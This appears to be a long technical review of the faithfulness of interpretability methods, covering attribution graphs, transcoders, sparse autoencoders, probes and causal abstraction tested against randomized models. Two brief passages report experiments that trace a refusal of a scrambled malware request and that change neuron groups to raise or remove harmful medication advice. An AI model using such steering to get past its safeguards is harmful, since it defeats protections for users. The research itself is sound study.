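Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, and for an 18-layer research model. They started by training transcoders. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output with a few active features out of a large dictionary. The features of a per-layer transcoder reproduce the output of one layer only. In the cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) that the team preferred, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

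$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of the real MLP output $y^{\ell}$. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training adjusts the encoder weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the decoder weights $W_{\text{dec}}$ to reduce the sum of the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and $y$ and a penalty on active features. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

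The replacement model is the original model with every MLP layer swapped for its reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on prompts where the original, a research model, predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two models' top predictions matched on 50% of these prompts.

Because the replacement model differs from the original so often, each prompt gets its own corrected version, called the local replacement model. This version includes three things as constants, all recorded from the original model's run on the prompt: the attention patterns, the denominators of the normalization layers, and the reconstruction error $e = y - \hat{y}$ at every layer and token. Adding the error makes each MLP output $\hat{y} + e = y$, so the local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original exactly.

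This exact match would hold for any transcoder, so it is no evidence that the graph is right. Even if a transcoder had learned nothing and always output zero, $e$ would equal $y$ and the match would still be perfect. The 50% figure is evidence, because it could have been much lower or higher.

With attention and normalization frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The contributions of one feature to another are therefore linear. The graph has nodes for the token embeddings, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

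$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from the source's decoder to the target's encoder, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A source with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2. All the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace them further back.

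Each edge is a form of gradient × input. The input is the source feature's activation, and the gradient is computed with the nonlinear steps frozen. The baseline is an activation of zero.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph using thresholds they call arbitrary. They estimate each node's influence on the output over all paths, keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total, and then prune the edges between them. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

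Finally, they group similar features by hand. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters here, so they merged the three features. The simplified graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's initial, and from those features to "DAG".

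Labelling features is error-prone even in arithmetic, where the researchers could check a feature on every two-digit sum. From text examples alone, they had concluded that one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

### Which parts depend on the model's weights

Suppose someone changed the model's weights but kept the trained transcoder. Some parts of the graph would change, and others would not:

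| Part of the graph | Source | Would it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature activations | Transcoder's encoder, applied to the model's residual stream | Yes, if the new weights are earlier in the network |
| Feature-to-feature weights through the residual stream | Transcoder only | No |
| Feature-to-feature weights through attention | Transcoder, plus the model's attention patterns and head weights | Yes |
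| Edges to the output | Transcoder, plus the model's output matrix | Yes |
| Error nodes | Model's MLP outputs minus the reconstructions | Yes |

The weights through the residual stream are products of the transcoder's decoder and encoder vectors, and they are the same for every prompt. If two features remained active after someone randomized the model, this part of their connection would have the same weight as before.

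A transcoder also computes its features from an MLP layer's input without using the layer's weights. Suppose that an MLP layer contributes 2.0 to some later feature, and that the transcoder reproduces 1.9 of this, leaving an error of 0.1. Suppose that this layer alone is then randomized and contributes only 0.3. Its input is unchanged, so the same transcoder features are active and still contribute 1.9, and the error node contributes $0.3 - 1.9 = -1.6$. The total is again correct. The graph still shows the features contributing 1.9, although the layer no longer computes anything similar. Only the error node shows the change, so a simplified diagram without error nodes would hide it completely.

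For this reason, a parameter randomization test of an attribution graph has two versions. In the first, researchers randomize the model and keep the transcoder. This tests whether the graph responds to the model or mostly reflects what the transcoder learned earlier. If they randomized the whole model, the graph would almost certainly change, because the encoder would receive vectors unlike any in its training data. Randomizing one layer at a time would be more informative. For each layer, researchers could measure how much of the change appears in the features and how much appears only in the error nodes.

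The other version retrains the transcoder on the randomized model and builds new graphs. This tests whether the whole procedure can produce convincing graphs from a network that has learned nothing. The new features would not correspond one to one with the old ones, so researchers would have to compare summary measures, such as the share of influence that passes through features or how well the graph predicts the effects of interventions. They would also need to train two transcoders separately on the original model to see how much these measures vary when the model stays the same.

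*Circuit Tracing* reports neither version. Retraining has a precedent, since researchers have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as a few active features, on random models. Those experiments examined individual features rather than whole graphs.

### Frozen attention and altered backward rules

Freezing attention removes part of the true gradient, as guided backpropagation does. An attention head's output is $o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$ and $v_i$ is the vector that the head reads from it. A small change in the network changes this output in two ways:

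$$do = \sum_i \alpha_i\, dv_i + \sum_i v_i\, d\alpha_i$$

The frozen version keeps only the first sum. The graph then shows what information moved between tokens, but not why the head attended to one token rather than another.

In some cases this leaves out the whole explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The model presumably attends to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt", as simpler models are known to do. The graph shows only that features for the earlier "Sally" promote "Sally" as the output. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the tokens after "(B)" in the prompt, but did not show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many cases in which this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless".

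Other methods alter the backward pass further. RelP, the variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that can replace the gradient in attribution patching, treats every nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses RelP to build graphs whose nodes are the model's own MLP neurons, without a transcoder. Llama's MLP layers use the SiLU function, $f(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. RelP replaces the function's slope, which describes the effect of a small change in input, with the ratio $f(z)/z = \sigma(z)$, which relates the current output to the current input. The two can differ in sign. At $z = -2$, the ratio is 0.12 and the slope is −0.09.

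RelP also blocks the gradient to the queries and keys and halves the gradient at every multiplication of two activations. Without the halving, gradient × input would credit each factor of $u \times v$ with the full product $uv$, so the two scores would sum to $2uv$. With these rules, the scores at each layer of the residual stream sum to the output logit. AttnLRP, another version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, also divides the credit for products, but passes some of that credit back through the attention weights instead of freezing them.

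Like guided backpropagation, these methods replace the true gradient with something cleaner or easier to interpret. But guided backpropagation fails because it deletes only negative signals, whereas freezing attention removes a whole pathway regardless of sign, and RelP multiplies positive and negative signals by the same constant.

The backward pass that computes an attribution graph is linear in the output that researchers choose to explain. If $u$ is the vector for that output, such as the direction that raises the logit of "Austin", the signal that reaches a node is $M^{T}u$, where the matrix $M$ depends on the prompt and the model. Flipping the sign of $u$ therefore flips the sign of every score, and subtracting the scores for "Dallas" from those for "Austin" gives the scores for the difference between the two logits. Guided backpropagation has neither property, because it deletes the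 negative parts of the signal, and flipping the sign changes which parts are negative.

A linear backward pass could still lose information about which output was chosen if $M$ were close to a rank-one matrix, as Sixt and colleagues found for rules that ignore negative contributions. RelP keeps the signs of the weights, so their proof does not cover it, and skip connections should also help preserve that information. Researchers could check this by repeating Sixt and colleagues' test with two unrelated output vectors.

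An attribution graph freezes attention patterns at their values from the forward pass. Randomizing the queries and keys would change those values, so the graph can depend on weights whose role it does not explain. Passing a randomization test would therefore not show that the graph explains attention.

ADAG has no transcoder to keep or retrain, so it needs only one version of the test and has no reconstruction errors. But its individual neurons are harder to interpret, so it automatically groups them by which tokens activate them and which outputs they promote, then uses language models to label the groups.

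### How much of the graph the features account for

Researchers report two scores for how much influence passes through features rather than error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out the definitions that Ameisen and colleagues introduced. Both start by taking the absolute value of every edge and dividing by the total for the node it enters:

$$\hat{A}_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{u \to v}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{u' \to v}|}$$

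Suppose a feature $T$ receives 1.2 from feature $P$, 0.6 from feature $Q$ and 0.6 from an error node. These are 50%, 25% and 25% of the input to $T$, so features account for $1.8 / 2.4 = 75\%$ of it.

The completeness score is the average of this percentage over all features and the output, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that can be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt without starting at an error node:

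$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_v f_v}{\sum_v B_v}, \qquad \text{replacement} = \sum_{e\, \in\, \text{tokens}} B_e$$

Here $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that comes from features or tokens, and $B_v$ is the node's total influence on the output over all paths, with the output itself counted as 1.

To see how the two differ, suppose that $T$ is the output's only source, that $P$ gets 60% of its input from tokens and 40% from an error node, and that $Q$ gets everything from tokens. The influence values are 1 for the output, 1 for $T$, 0.5 for $P$ and 0.25 for $Q$:

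$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1(1) + 1(0.75) + 0.5(0.6) + 0.25(1)}{1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25} = \frac{2.3}{2.75} \approx 0.84$$

$$\text{replacement} = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.55$$

The replacement score is lower because errors compound along a path. If features accounted for 90% of the input at every step, only 59% of the influence would remain after five steps.

Zhuo and colleagues compared four ways of training a CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 36-layer model. The methods differ in how they limit the number of active features. These are the results, with scores averaged over 100 prompts:

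| Method | Active features per token | Variance not reconstructed | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Fixed number per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Selection across a batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Selection across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

JumpReLU reconstructed the MLP outputs worst but had the second-best scores. Zhuo and colleagues say this is because it had more active features, which gave influence more paths that avoid error nodes. A graph can therefore score higher because it has more active features, even if the transcoder is less accurate.

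*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports higher values on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness. These models are smaller, and the Llama model has only 16 layers, so errors have fewer places to enter. When the team tried to train a transcoder directly for a high replacement score, training became unstable and the results were noisy.

The absolute values in the definition can also make a graph look more complete than it is. Suppose a feature receives +5 and −5 from two other features and +1 from an error node. The two features cancel, so its value of 1 comes entirely from the error. Yet $10/11$, or 91%, of its input would count as accounted for in the scores.

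Pruning lowers the scores again, because every removed node counts as an error. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a graph pruned to 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. The hand-drawn diagrams in *Circuit Tracing* show even less, and the researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour those diagrams explain.

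Error nodes can dominate the graph when the text is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal features came from.

A graph with a perfect score could still be incomplete, because neither score counts the computation that determines the attention patterns. The graphs also show only active features, so they leave out features whose suppression led to the model's answer. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognizing a name suppresses them. Explaining why it gives an invented answer requires knowing why those features were inactive. The researchers can add inactive features to a graph, but they have to know which ones to look for.

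Neither set of published scores includes a randomized model for comparison. It is therefore unclear how much of a completeness score of 0.9 reflects what the model learned and how much a transcoder would achieve on any network with the same architecture.

### What the intervention tests confirm

Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. They typically set a group of features to the negative of their normal values over a range of layers, keep the attention patterns fixed, and measure the effect on later features and the output.

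Haiku's graph for the prompt "36+59=" shows one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last digit but left the size mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This would fit a model that added 9 to itself to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have made the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. These results support the separation of the two pathways more than they support any exact account of what happens inside them.

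A successful intervention is not always evidence for the graph. The weight of an edge from feature A to feature B is computed from A's decoder and B's encoder, so with attention frozen, suppressing A must lower B by about the predicted amount, and in some settings the agreement is guaranteed. If the graph shows that A activates B, B activates C and C promotes a word, only the effects on C and on the word can show the graph to be wrong.

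The researchers also had considerable freedom in how they ran these experiments. They tried several layer ranges and usually reported the one with the largest effect, and they chose the strength of each intervention from experience. In the acronym example, reversing the feature for "A as the second letter" had little effect on "DAG" until they made the intervention five times as strong. They suspect weak effects arise because a feature captures only part of the mechanism. They may be right, but this explanation also makes it easy to explain away a failed prediction.

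Their broader tests are more convincing. In graphs for 20 prompts, they ablated every feature and compared the change in each later feature with the influence the graph predicted. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.72. Some of this agreement is probably built in, because the comparison includes features with direct connections. But in a test that also used 20 prompts, a feature's total influence over all paths was a better predictor than its direct edge or its activation of how much ablating it changed the output. This suggests that the longer paths contain real information.

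When the same change was made in the original model and in the local replacement model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The agreement became much worse over the following layers, especially in the size of the effects. The largest transcoders matched the direction of the effects slightly less well than smaller ones, even though they reconstructed activations better, so better reconstruction does not guarantee that a transcoder responds to changes as the model does. A graph may be fairly reliable for effects over a few layers and much less reliable for a chain that runs through the whole model.

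*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) adds a control that the original case studies lacked. Ameisen was also the lead author of *Circuit Tracing*. The two gave open Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the next word is "accountant". The graphs contained features for "accountant" before the model had produced the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. As a control, they multiplied randomly chosen active features, which did not help, although ablating random features sometimes did harm.

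Hanna and Ameisen then froze all the other features, so that the features for "accountant" could affect the output only directly, and the effects became much weaker. The word features therefore work partly through later features that promote "a" or "an", as the graphs had indicated. An intervention can disconfirm this kind of indirect effect. The interventions hardly affected sentences that required "a", the more common article, so the finding applies only when the model has to depart from its usual choice.

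In ADAG, the interventions act on groups of the model's own neurons. When Arora, Wu and their colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it gave "Austin" a probability of about 96%. Setting the neurons labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing the group that begins the name of a capital city made "Texas" the top answer, with 93.4%. Both results fit the labels. Interventions on most other groups had little effect.

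The same method gave mixed results on a prompt that leads the model to give harmful advice about pills. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of responses without any intervention. These are the percentages after the researchers removed or doubled each of five groups of neurons. The correlation measures whether the harmful advice was more common for variants of the prompt in which the group had a higher attribution:

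| Label of the group | Correlation | Removed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behaved as their correlations suggest, but the third and fourth did the opposite. Removing the third group, labelled "medication safety deflection", eliminated harmful advice, although the label implies that it should have made such advice more common. Arora and colleagues suggest that this group is needed for following instructions in general, which could explain the result. Removing the fourth group, labelled "unsafe", doubled the rate of harmful advice. The labels and correlations were useful for choosing what to test, but they did not reliably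 predict the results.

### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder can skip

A CLT feature can write to every later layer, so it can reproduce the result of a later computation without representing that computation. Suppose one MLP layer copies an input $x$ to a new direction, $m_1 = x$, and a later layer reads the copy and doubles it, $m_2 = 2m_1$. Per-layer transcoders could use one feature for each step. But a single early CLT feature that reads $x$ could write $x$ to the first layer's output and $2x$ to the second's. Neither solution has any reconstruction error.

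The sparsity penalty is lower for the shortcut. It sums $\tanh(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert\, a)$ over the features, where $\lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert$ is the norm of all of a feature's decoder weights taken together, $a$ is the feature's activation, and $c$ is a constant. When $x = 1$ and $c$ is small, the penalty is about $c(1 + 2) = 3c$ for the two faithful features and about $c\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} = 2.24c$ for the single feature. When $c$ is large, each active feature adds about 1, so the shortcut's penalty is about half as large.

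An intervention distinguishes the two. Setting $m_1$ to zero in the real model also makes $m_2$ zero. In the replacement with the shortcut, $m_2$ stays at $2x$ because the feature does not take $m_1$ as input. Ordinary data would not reveal the difference if $m_1$ always equals $x$.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a real case in which a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may be unfaithful to the model. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen activating a feature for Denmark, after which the city and country features reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph did not show this reinforcement. The researchers acknowledge that if the reinforcement also happens in the model, the CLT graph is unfaithful.

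The 2026 post *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, by Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues, makes the general objection. Zhuo and colleagues summarize one of its observations: early features can write to all later layers with little extra penalty. Zhuo and colleagues' own measurements show the same tendency. When their CLT could distribute its active features freely across layers, it used 13.8 per token in layer 3 but only 0.9 in the last layer, where earlier features did part of the reconstruction. This shows that the shortcut is available and that the trained CLT uses features that write across layers, but not that a particular graph has skipped a step the model takes.

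One reply is that some skipped steps only repeat information. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying a piece of information to stop newer content from outweighing it. A per-layer transcoder represents this as a chain of nearly identical features. In the Copenhagen example, one such chain had seven features, all for Copenhagen. A CLT can replace the chain with a single feature, which makes the graph easier to read and avoids a break in the path when one feature in the chain is missing. This reply supports merging the Copenhagen features, but not omitting the exchange with Denmark.

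Ameisen and colleagues also point out that a CLT has to reproduce the output of every MLP layer on a wide range of text, not just the model's final answer. This requirement rules out some false mechanisms, but not the shortcut in the doubling example, which reproduces every layer's output perfectly.

Their strongest reply is a comparison of how the two kinds of transcoder respond to changes. Per-layer transcoders, which cannot skip layers in this way, matched the direction of the original model's responses about as well as CLTs did. Their errors were smaller one layer after the change, but in the largest versions the errors grew slightly faster over later layers. CLTs are thus not clearly less faithful on average, but an individual graph can still omit a step that the model takes. To test a claim that the model goes directly from A to C, researchers need to suppress the suspected intermediate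 step in the real model and check whether C changes.

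## Feature and circuit methods applied to random networks

Researchers have run methods related to attribution graphs from start to finish on random networks, though Ameisen and colleagues did not build attribution graphs for a randomized model. These experiments are the closest counterparts of the 2018 saliency-map tests, and in most of them the explanations of the random network scored well.

There are three ways to read such a result. The method may ignore the model and return similar explanations for any network, as guided backpropagation nearly did. The metric may be too weak, giving high scores to poor explanations too. Or the random network may preserve structure that was already in the text, in which case the method has correctly found something that did not come from training. Yona and Greenfeld raised this last possibility for images, noting that a random network may respond to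 the only digit in a picture.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder and a decoder, like a transcoder, but it reconstructs the same activations that it reads. The encoder determines which features are active, and the decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

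| Version | Weights of the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned matrix | Learned |
| Re-randomized throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned matrix | Random |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own starting weights | Random |
| Noise control | Learned | A new random vector at every occurrence |

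In the noise control, the word "small" has a different vector each time it appears, so the model cannot recognize it.

Each SAE's score is based on a sample of 100 of its features. For each one, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a description based on the texts that activated the feature most. The same model was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

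On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to chance. The randomized versions did worse on the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The SAEs' reconstruction scores for trained and randomized models were also generally closer to each other than to those for the noise control.

The noise control shows that the procedure does not give high scores to everything. High scores seem to require a consistent vector for each token, which a random transformer provides. The residual stream also carries each token's embedding to later layers. The SAE for Pythia-6.9B has $64 \times 4096 = 262{,}144$ features, about five for every token in the vocabulary, enough to give each token its own feature.

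The published examples fit this explanation. In one randomized model, a layer 20 feature responded to the token "Stark" in "Tony Stark" and "Starkville", and in another, a layer 12 feature responded to "small". Such features are easy to recognize, though the Llama model sometimes described them poorly. For example, it described the "Stark" feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

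Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate trained from random models. They calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has $H = 0$, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has $H = 3$. The average $H$ rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the randomized models.

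High entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract, because the noise control also had high entropy. Entropy and description score together are more informative. In the random models, features that responded to many tokens tended to have poor descriptions, while some of these broad features in the trained model had accurate ones. The average score does not show this difference because it weights a feature for one token and a feature for a complex idea equally.

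The average score is also insensitive to SAE quality. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with a much smaller dictionary and only four active features per token reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard SAEs, but their feature descriptions scored about as well.

Simple algebra shows how random weights can preserve sparse structure. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few active features, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. A random matrix $W$ turns it into

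$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few features are active, so an SAE trained on the output could find the features that were already in the input. A random network may also add sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed data without sparse structure through a small random network, the output became easier to describe with a few features. Some of the structure that SAEs find in random transformers could therefore come from the architecture, but Heap and colleagues left open how much.

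They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from a trained model than from a random one, and they cite a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones. That result is compatible with theirs, since a concept such as a knight fork does not correspond to a single input token. The evidence supports their narrower conclusion that a high average description score does not show that an SAE has found learned computation.

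### Trained models with partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the experiment by keeping the language model trained and making parts of the SAE random. One version froze the decoder at random values and trained the rest. Another froze the encoder's weights at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. The third, the "soft-frozen" version, let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting value stayed at 0.8 or above.

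These are the results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features per token:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always predicts the average activation. The probing test selects the feature that best separates texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that feature classifies them, with chance at 0.5. In the editing test, researchers replace some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then output that Paris is in Japan but that its people still speak French. The score averages how often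 the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

Korznikov and colleagues' baselines come surprisingly close to fully trained SAEs, which is a fairer summary than their conclusion that the baselines match them. They cite 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, and neither baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. Across two models, three layers and several versions of the SAE, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for editing.

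The editing score should also be compared with the score for an edit that changes nothing. Such an edit would fail to alter the intended fact but preserve all the others, for an average of about 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.554 is only a little better. On layer 19 of the same model, nearly all the SAEs, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could not distinguish good features from bad ones there.

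The soft-frozen decoder, which did match the trained SAE on editing, is less random than it looks. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value $w_0$ can have the form

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $w_0$. The decoder can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction it has learned. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. With a limit of 0.95 instead of 0.8, a learned direction could still reach a similarity of 0.31, and the editing score fell only to 0.681. This baseline shows that features can stay close to random starting points and still be useful for editing, but it does not show that random features are.

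Korznikov and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini describe the features and predict from each description which texts activated the feature. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained SAE 0.90. This test depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen SAE trains its encoder freely. The SAE with a frozen encoder is a better control, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so the description score does depend on what the encoder learns.

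A random encoder can produce describable features because it still takes the activations of a trained model as input, and those activations probably place related texts close together. A random direction with a high threshold can then pick out a group of similar passages. The probing test makes success even easier because it selects the best of 73,728 features for each concept.

The most direct evidence that a score is too weak comes from artificial data with known features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations in 100 dimensions by adding up about 20 features at a time from a set of 3,200. Three of four types of SAE explained about two thirds of the variance yet found almost none of the true features; one recovered only 3. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%, mainly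 the most common ones.

On Gemma, TopK's partly random versions were about as competitive as those of the other SAE types, which weakens TopK's success as a defence of SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues therefore attribute that success to the simplified data. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. They did not test transcoders and do not assume that transcoders would show the same gaps.

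### Probes on random language models

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. When a linear probe succeeds, researchers often conclude that the model represents the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. They found apparently significant brain responses because they had not corrected for the large number of comparisons. The paper reproduces this mistake using a BERT with random weights, in which some components of the activations correlate with the sentiment of film reviews. A standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove these correlations.

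Three larger experiments are harder to dismiss. In each, the researchers trained probes on a pretrained model and on 100 copies with newly randomized weights. In one, they trained a linear probe on each layer of BERT to predict the sentiment of 1,000 IMDB sentences from activations averaged over the tokens. At every layer, the probes on the pretrained model did much better than guessing but were statistically indistinguishable from the probes on the random models.

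A random model can do well here because each word still has its own vector. If word $w$ has the vector $e_w$ and occurs $n_w$ times among $L$ tokens, a probe with weights $u$ computes, from the average of the embeddings,

$$u \cdot \frac{1}{L}\sum_w n_w\, e_w = \frac{1}{L}\sum_w n_w\,(u \cdot e_w)$$

This gives each word its own score, $u \cdot e_w$. Training the probe can make the score positive for "superb" and negative for "dull", although the model has learned nothing about either word. The later random layers distort this information but apparently leave much of it intact.

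The result shows that beating chance is not evidence of learning in this setting. Pretraining may still have taught BERT something about sentiment. The pretrained model's advantage over the random ones grew in the later layers, and a probe on averaged activations may miss information that depends on word order.

For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers of BERT did significantly better than the random models. Many words usually belong to one part of speech, so recognizing the word is often enough to identify its part of speech. The researchers therefore focus on how much the pretrained model outperforms the random models, rather than how much it outperforms guessing.

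The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160M represents where places are, by predicting latitude and longitude from the tokens of their names. Here the random models kept the learned embeddings, and only the layers above were random. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers lowered it to about 0.38, and the learned layers did slightly better than that. By the final layers, this small difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random results, because the 100 random models gave nearly identical results.

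This comparison keeps the learned embeddings, so it tests what the layers above them contribute. It does not test whether training taught the model geography, because the embeddings were also learned in training. In all three experiments, the probes detected information that was present in the activations, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the model had computed it.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

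Interventions are supposed to solve this problem by showing that a model uses the information. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. For IOI, the task with John and Mary, one simple algorithm uses a single variable to record which of the two names is repeated, then answers with the other name. Replacing the variable's value with its value from a sentence that repeats the other name switches the algorithm's answer.

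To try this on a network, researchers have to find the variable in its hidden state $h$. They train an invertible function $\phi$, the alignment map, that rewrites $h$ as two parts, $\phi(h) = (v, r)$, where $v$ stands for the variable and $r$ for everything else. They then combine $v_2$ from one sentence with $r_1$ from another, convert the result back to a hidden state and let the network continue:

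$$h' = \phi^{-1}(v_2,\, r_1)$$

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Most studies allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative without such a restriction, because some map gives a perfect match between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The main conditions are that different inputs always lead to different hidden states and that the later layers can produce every answer from some hidden state. The proof also assumes a countable set of inputs and a network large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

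Intuitively, a sufficiently complex map can compute the variable itself, even if the network does not use it. Because every input has its own hidden state, $\phi$ can identify the input and write the correct value into $v$. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can return whichever hidden state makes the network give the desired answer.

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that don't. They used an invertible neural network as the map and ran their experiments on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100% on IOI. The two smallest models had not learned the task even after full training. The algorithm could still be matched to them, but with a lower IIA than when their weights were random.

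These results are for sentences held out from the map's training, so the map did more than memorize. The random models must have preserved enough information about the order of the names for the map to use. But IIA is meant to show that a model uses a variable, and a random model has no learned procedure for using this one, so the procedure came from the map. Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to a method whose results don't depend on the model.

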